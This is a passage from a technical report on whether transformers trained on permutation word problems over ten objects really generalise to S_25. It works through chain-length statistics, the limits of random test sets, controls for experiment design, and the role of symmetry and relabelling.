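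For current models on short programs and ordinary text, the evidence fits the second view better. Removing negative eigenvalues greatly reduces accuracy on swaps but barely changes how efficiently a model learns text, and the code world model failed mainly on strings. The first view is more convincing for long programs that keep reusing their own results, since commercial models that handled simple assignments failed on them. But those models also failed on solvable problems, so this supports testing long chains of dependent updates in general more than testing S_5 in particular.

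## What would success on a larger group establish?

Success on a larger group shows that a model can solve words like those in the test. It does not show that the model has a method for every group size, or even that the test was harder than training. In the test on 25 objects, the model had to distinguish more moving objects, but each one probably moved less than half as often as in training.

### Strong and weak claims

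The most ambitious claim about the S_25 model is that it has learned a method that someone could extend to any n by adding tokens, positions and perhaps layers, without changing the rule. The model itself can't handle every n, because it has no token for a 26th object and only 50 positions. Accuracy alone can't establish that the method would extend. That would take an explanation of the network's internal workings complete enough to turn into a program with n as a parameter, and the program should also predict the network's mistakes. The traces that probing has found in other transformers are not this specific.

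A weaker claim is that the model is right on every 24-letter word in S_25. There are 625^24, or about 10^67, such words, so supporting it requires either a proof based on the model's weights or tests aimed at the hardest words. A large random sample is enough to show that the model is right on nearly all typical words. Showing that it handles more moving objects than in training, at a fixed length, requires a comparison in which only the number of moving objects changes.

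Readers can easily mistake one of these claims for another. For example, Kvinge cites the S_25 result as showing that transformers can generalise a computation from small symmetric groups to larger ones. This fairly describes the words tested, but it sounds like the claim about every n, which Petschack and colleagues leave open.

An overall score on larger groups can also hide large differences between kinds of question. The model in *Deep Learning of Topological Equivalence Classes* decides whether two lists of group elements are topologically equivalent. After training on small groups, it was right on 79.5% of pairs from larger groups. Its accuracy was 82.3% when the two lists generated different groups, but only 59.4% when they generated the same cyclic group and 55.7% for other commutative groups, where guessing would give 50%. The paper includes the caveat that an individual element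 could appear in both the training and test sets, even though no group did.

### How often each object moves

In the S_25 test, the number of times an object moves is the length of the chain a model has to follow. The following calculation of chain length is original to this report. It assumes that each letter names two places, drawn uniformly and independently from the m places in use.

A letter moves a given object if exactly one of the two names is the object's current place. The probability of this is

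2 × (1/m) × (1 − 1/m),

which is 0.18 for ten objects and 0.0768 for 25. Over 24 letters, an object therefore moves 24 × 0.18 = 4.3 times on average in training, but only 24 × 0.0768 = 1.8 times in the test. With 25 objects, it would take about 56 letters to restore the training average.

The probability is the same wherever the object currently is, so the number of moves follows a binomial distribution:

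| Moves per object | Training: 10 objects, 24 letters | Test: 25 objects, 24 letters | 25 objects, 56 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.3 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| None | 0.9% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 or more | 44% | 3.3% | 43% |
| 8 or more | 5.3% | 0.03% | 6.3% |
| 10 or more | 0.6% | 0.0005% | 1.0% |

The conclusion that chains are shorter in the test does not depend much on the assumption about random letters. With 25 objects, 24 letters can produce an average of at most 1.92 moves per object. Training words have a higher average unless more than 60% of their letters do nothing. For a model that follows one object at a time, the S_10 training words are therefore probably harder than the test words, although Petschack and colleagues describe their method as training on simpler versions of a task.

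### Tracing one answer backwards

To find which object ends up in a given place, one can start at the end of the word and look for the latest letter that names that place. The object came from the other place in that letter. One then looks for the latest earlier letter that names the new place, and so on. Take this word on 25 objects:

(7 12), (3 19), (12 4), (21 8), (19 16), (4 25), (3 7), (25 10)

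Tracing the object in place 10 backwards leads to places 25, 4, 12 and finally 7, where it started. This took four look-ups, and the other four letters did not affect the answer.

A chain of k moves passes through at most k + 1 places. The chain of an object that moves at most nine times therefore fits within ten places, and the same relevant letters could occur in the same positions in a training word. By the calculation above, more than 99.999% of objects in random test words move at most nine times. A model that had learned to trace objects would hardly ever have to follow a longer chain than could have occurred in training.

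Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) proved in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* that certain simplified transformers generalise to longer inputs when their internal behaviour on long inputs can be simulated by their behaviour on short ones. The theorem does not cover a growing number of objects, but the same idea could explain the success on S_25.

The new part of the test is the rest of the word, which names about 21 places instead of at most ten. How much harder this makes the task depends on the model's method. Tracing backwards may become easier, because fewer letters name each place and so there are fewer candidates for the latest one. Scanning becomes harder, because the model has to store the product of each block. In the test, a block of 12 random letters names about 16 different places on average, so its product can move more objects than any training product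 did. High accuracy therefore rules out a method that can store only ten displaced objects, which is a real finding about size generalisation.

### What random test words miss

A model that follows an object correctly for up to nine moves but always fails at the tenth would still get 99.99% of random test words right, because only about one word in 8,000 contains an object that moves ten times or more. It would have a 28% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 10,000 words.

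A model with error rate p gets N independent random words right with probability (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. At 95% confidence, a model that makes no mistakes on 1,000 words could therefore still have an error rate of up to 0.3%. With 10,000 words, the limit is 0.03%. A single mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/N. Petschack and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy but do not give the number of test words, so readers cannot calculate the limit for their model.

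The limit applies only to words drawn in the same way as the test words. For example, the word (1 2), (2 3), (3 4), …, (24 25) carries object 1 through all 25 places. The probability that a random 24-letter word moves any one object at every letter is below 10^−25, so even a test of a billion words would almost certainly contain no such word. Training would not contain one either, since the longest chain among eight million random training words would probably have about 17 moves.

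*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) illustrates the same problem with paths through a graph. It trained small transformers to choose the next step towards a goal, and measured difficulty by how many steps ahead the model has to search. Random graphs usually require only one or two steps, and searches become exponentially rarer as they get longer. A model trained on random graphs had low accuracy on five-step searches, even though its training data included some. A model trained on equal numbers of searches of every length up to 20 was nearly perfect. When the longest searches in training were 12 steps, the model could also solve searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

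Since long chains are rare in random data, experimenters have to include them deliberately. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) does this with graph problems that require searches of 2 to 800 steps, and uses ten examples for each combination of search length and number of branches. This covers difficult cases that random sampling would miss, but a model could answer all ten correctly and still have an error rate of 26%. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses a modified version of the same data set, because long searches are also rare in real reasoning data.

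A similar test for group words is easy to build. The experimenter picks an object and decides which letters in a word should move it. Each of those letters includes the object's current place, and the other letters do not. The experimenter could then generate 1,000 words for each chain length of 5, 10, 15 and 20 moves, and report accuracy separately for each length.

Training is also harder when the words that distinguish a correct model from a wrong one are rare. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied how many random words are needed to tell the two models apart. In their worst case, a word distinguishes them only after a certain number of particular letters have occurred. With two possible letters and ten required occurrences, only one in 1,024 ten-letter words is informative, compared with 59% of 20-letter words.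 Longer training words can therefore be much more useful than additional short ones.

### What to hold fixed

The S_25 experiment held word length and vocabulary fixed, while the number of moving objects rose and the chains got shorter. The table shows what an experimenter can learn by keeping each of these four properties the same in training and test.

| Held fixed | How to do it | What this rules out |
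|---|---|---|
| Chain length | In training, use 10 random letters on ten objects and 14 that do nothing, so that objects move about 1.8 times in both training and test | Success because each object moves less often in the test |
| Word length | Use 24 letters in both | Failure because of unfamiliar positions |
| Vocabulary | Use every name in training | Failure because of untrained tokens |
| Number of moving objects | Let ten objects move in both, but make some of them move more often in the test | Failure because there are too many objects to keep apart |

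Each control also limits what success can show. For example, if the vocabulary is fixed, success is not evidence that the model could use a new name.

A better design would use 56-letter words in both training and testing, since testing the existing model on 56 letters would restore the chain length but introduce positions it was not trained on. Training words would move ten objects and contain between 10 and 56 random letters, with the rest doing nothing, to get the model used to different amounts of padding. One test would have 25 moving objects and 24 random letters, which gives the short chains of the original test. The other would have 56 random letters and chains of 4.3 moves on average. Shorter chains would be a likely reason for the model's success on S_25 if it passed the first test and failed the second, but not if it passed both.

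Controls should also remove shortcuts to the answer. In Todd and colleagues' experiment, where symbols changed meaning between sequences, the model could answer about 90% of questions after 200 products by copying an earlier product. Accuracy on questions where copying was impossible stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly, a pattern that the overall score would have partly hidden.

### Finite tests and limits on all sizes

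A perfect score on S_25 would not conflict with the circuit limits on fixed-depth transformers, because those limits concern how a circuit must grow as its input grows, and S_25 is a single size. In principle, a circuit of a few layers could store the answer to each of the 10^67 words and look it up. Such a circuit would be impossibly large, but the theorems do not exclude it. For this reason, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* counts an architecture as solving a word problem only if a single model is right on every word. Perfect scores on 25, 50 and 100 objects would still cover only three sizes.

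For programs in C-RASP, the counting language, a test on every word up to a certain length could guarantee success at every length, if we knew what that length was. For any maximum program size, there is a length such that any two programs that agree on every word up to that length also agree on all longer words. But Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute an upper bound on this length, even for programs with only two levels of counting. Their proof translates each equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts some word exactly when the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has one.

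For transformers with fixed precision, such a bound does exist, but Yang and colleagues show that it is exponential in the size of the model. Henry and colleagues also prove that two such transformers without position encodings must agree on every word if they agree on all words up to a certain length. This theorem cannot certify a solution to a group word problem, because it only compares these transformers with each other, and no fixed-precision transformer can compute the product for any non-trivial group at every length.

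These results concern longer words with a fixed set of letters. For larger objects, *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory that identifies each small instance with an equivalent larger one. For example, a permutation of ten objects is equivalent to a permutation of 25 that leaves the other 15 in place. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) distinguishes two properties a model can have in this theory, compatibility and continuity. With compatibility alone, predictions carry over only to larger inputs that are exactly equivalent to a training input, while with continuity they also carry over to inputs that are close to one.

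Neither property easily explains the success on S_25, because the test permutations are not equivalent to training permutations or, by the most obvious measure, close to them. A permutation that moves 21 objects must disagree with any permutation that moves at most ten on at least 11 of the 25 objects. The training and test data are similar in the chains of individual objects, so a useful theory would have to measure closeness between those chains.

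Success with one pair of training and test sizes is also a poor guide to other pairs. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models with up to three billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits, whereas training on 30 digits could lead to success on 60. For permutations, an experimenter could train separate models with 5, 10 and 15 moving objects and test each on several larger numbers. A steady pattern across these tests would be better evidence of a general method than one high score, but it would not prove that the models had learned one.

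### Does relabelling give the answer away?

Random relabelling shows the model every object in every role, so a critic could object that the experimenters supplied the generalisation themselves. A defender can reply that this symmetry is the structure worth learning, because it holds in every symmetric group. In S_25, for example, nothing distinguishes object 7 from object 19, and a swap works the same way for any pair of places.

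But the symmetry does not determine what a model should do with more than ten moving objects. A model could give the correct product when a word names at most ten different places, and otherwise leave every object where it started. Relabelling a word would relabel this model's answer in the same way, so it treats all names alike. It would be right on every training word but wrong on almost every test word. Since neither the training data nor the symmetry rules this model out, the step from ten moving objects to 25 counts as the trained model's own generalisation. Treating all 25 names alike does not count, because the model learned that from the training data.

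Designers can also build the symmetry into the architecture. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, process the input once for each interchangeable name, marking that name differently from all the others. They use the same weights each time, so renaming the symbols in the input is guaranteed to rename them in the output, and new names need no new weights. Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, use a similar idea for Sudoku. They trained a model on 9 × 9 puzzles, and it generalised to 16 × 16 and 25 × 25 puzzles, which contain new symbols. Comparable models without the built-in symmetry could not. As *G-RRM* (2026) explains, training on puzzles with relabelled symbols does not help with unseen symbols, because each one still needs its own trained vector.

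The designer builds in these models' ability to accept a new symbol, but the models have to learn the rules for filling in a puzzle. Success on a larger puzzle therefore still shows that what they learned about those rules carries over to some extent. The same distinction would apply to a permutation model with built-in symmetry.

Relabelling the training data does not even guarantee that a model treats all names alike. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examined a Sudoku model whose training had included relabelled puzzles. Giving it nine relabelled versions of each test puzzle improved exact accuracy by 18.2%. Had the model treated all digits alike, every version would have led to the same answer, so the extra versions could not have helped.

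Işık and Li measure this consistency in a way that would also work for S_25. They relabel a word in several ways, record the model's answer to each version and undo the relabelling in each answer. If n versions lead to u different answers, the score is 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1). Ten versions with three different answers score 0.78, and perfect consistency scores 1. A model can be consistent and wrong, as the imaginary model above shows, so this score should accompany accuracy.

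A test of whether a model can extend a symmetry by itself has to leave part of that symmetry out of the training data. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits in eight orientations, but left out the upright version of one digit. The networks did much worse on that version, even though they had seen every other digit in all eight orientations. They improved when the training orientations were closer together. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture does not already contain.

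*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. Small transformers were trained to classify three-dimensional shapes that had been shifted, rotated or rescaled by limited amounts, and their learned invariance extended to larger changes. The two results may be compatible. Attention can compare points using inner products, which rotation leaves unchanged, so the architecture makes rotational symmetry easy to represent, whereas a table with a separate vector for every object or swap doesn't make symmetry easier to represent.

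An equivalent experiment on permutations would relabel objects 1 to 20 freely, but let objects 21 to 25 move at most once in any training word. The model would have trained vectors for all 25 objects but would not have seen them all in the same roles. If it could still track objects 21 to 25 through several moves, it would have extended the symmetry to them on its own.
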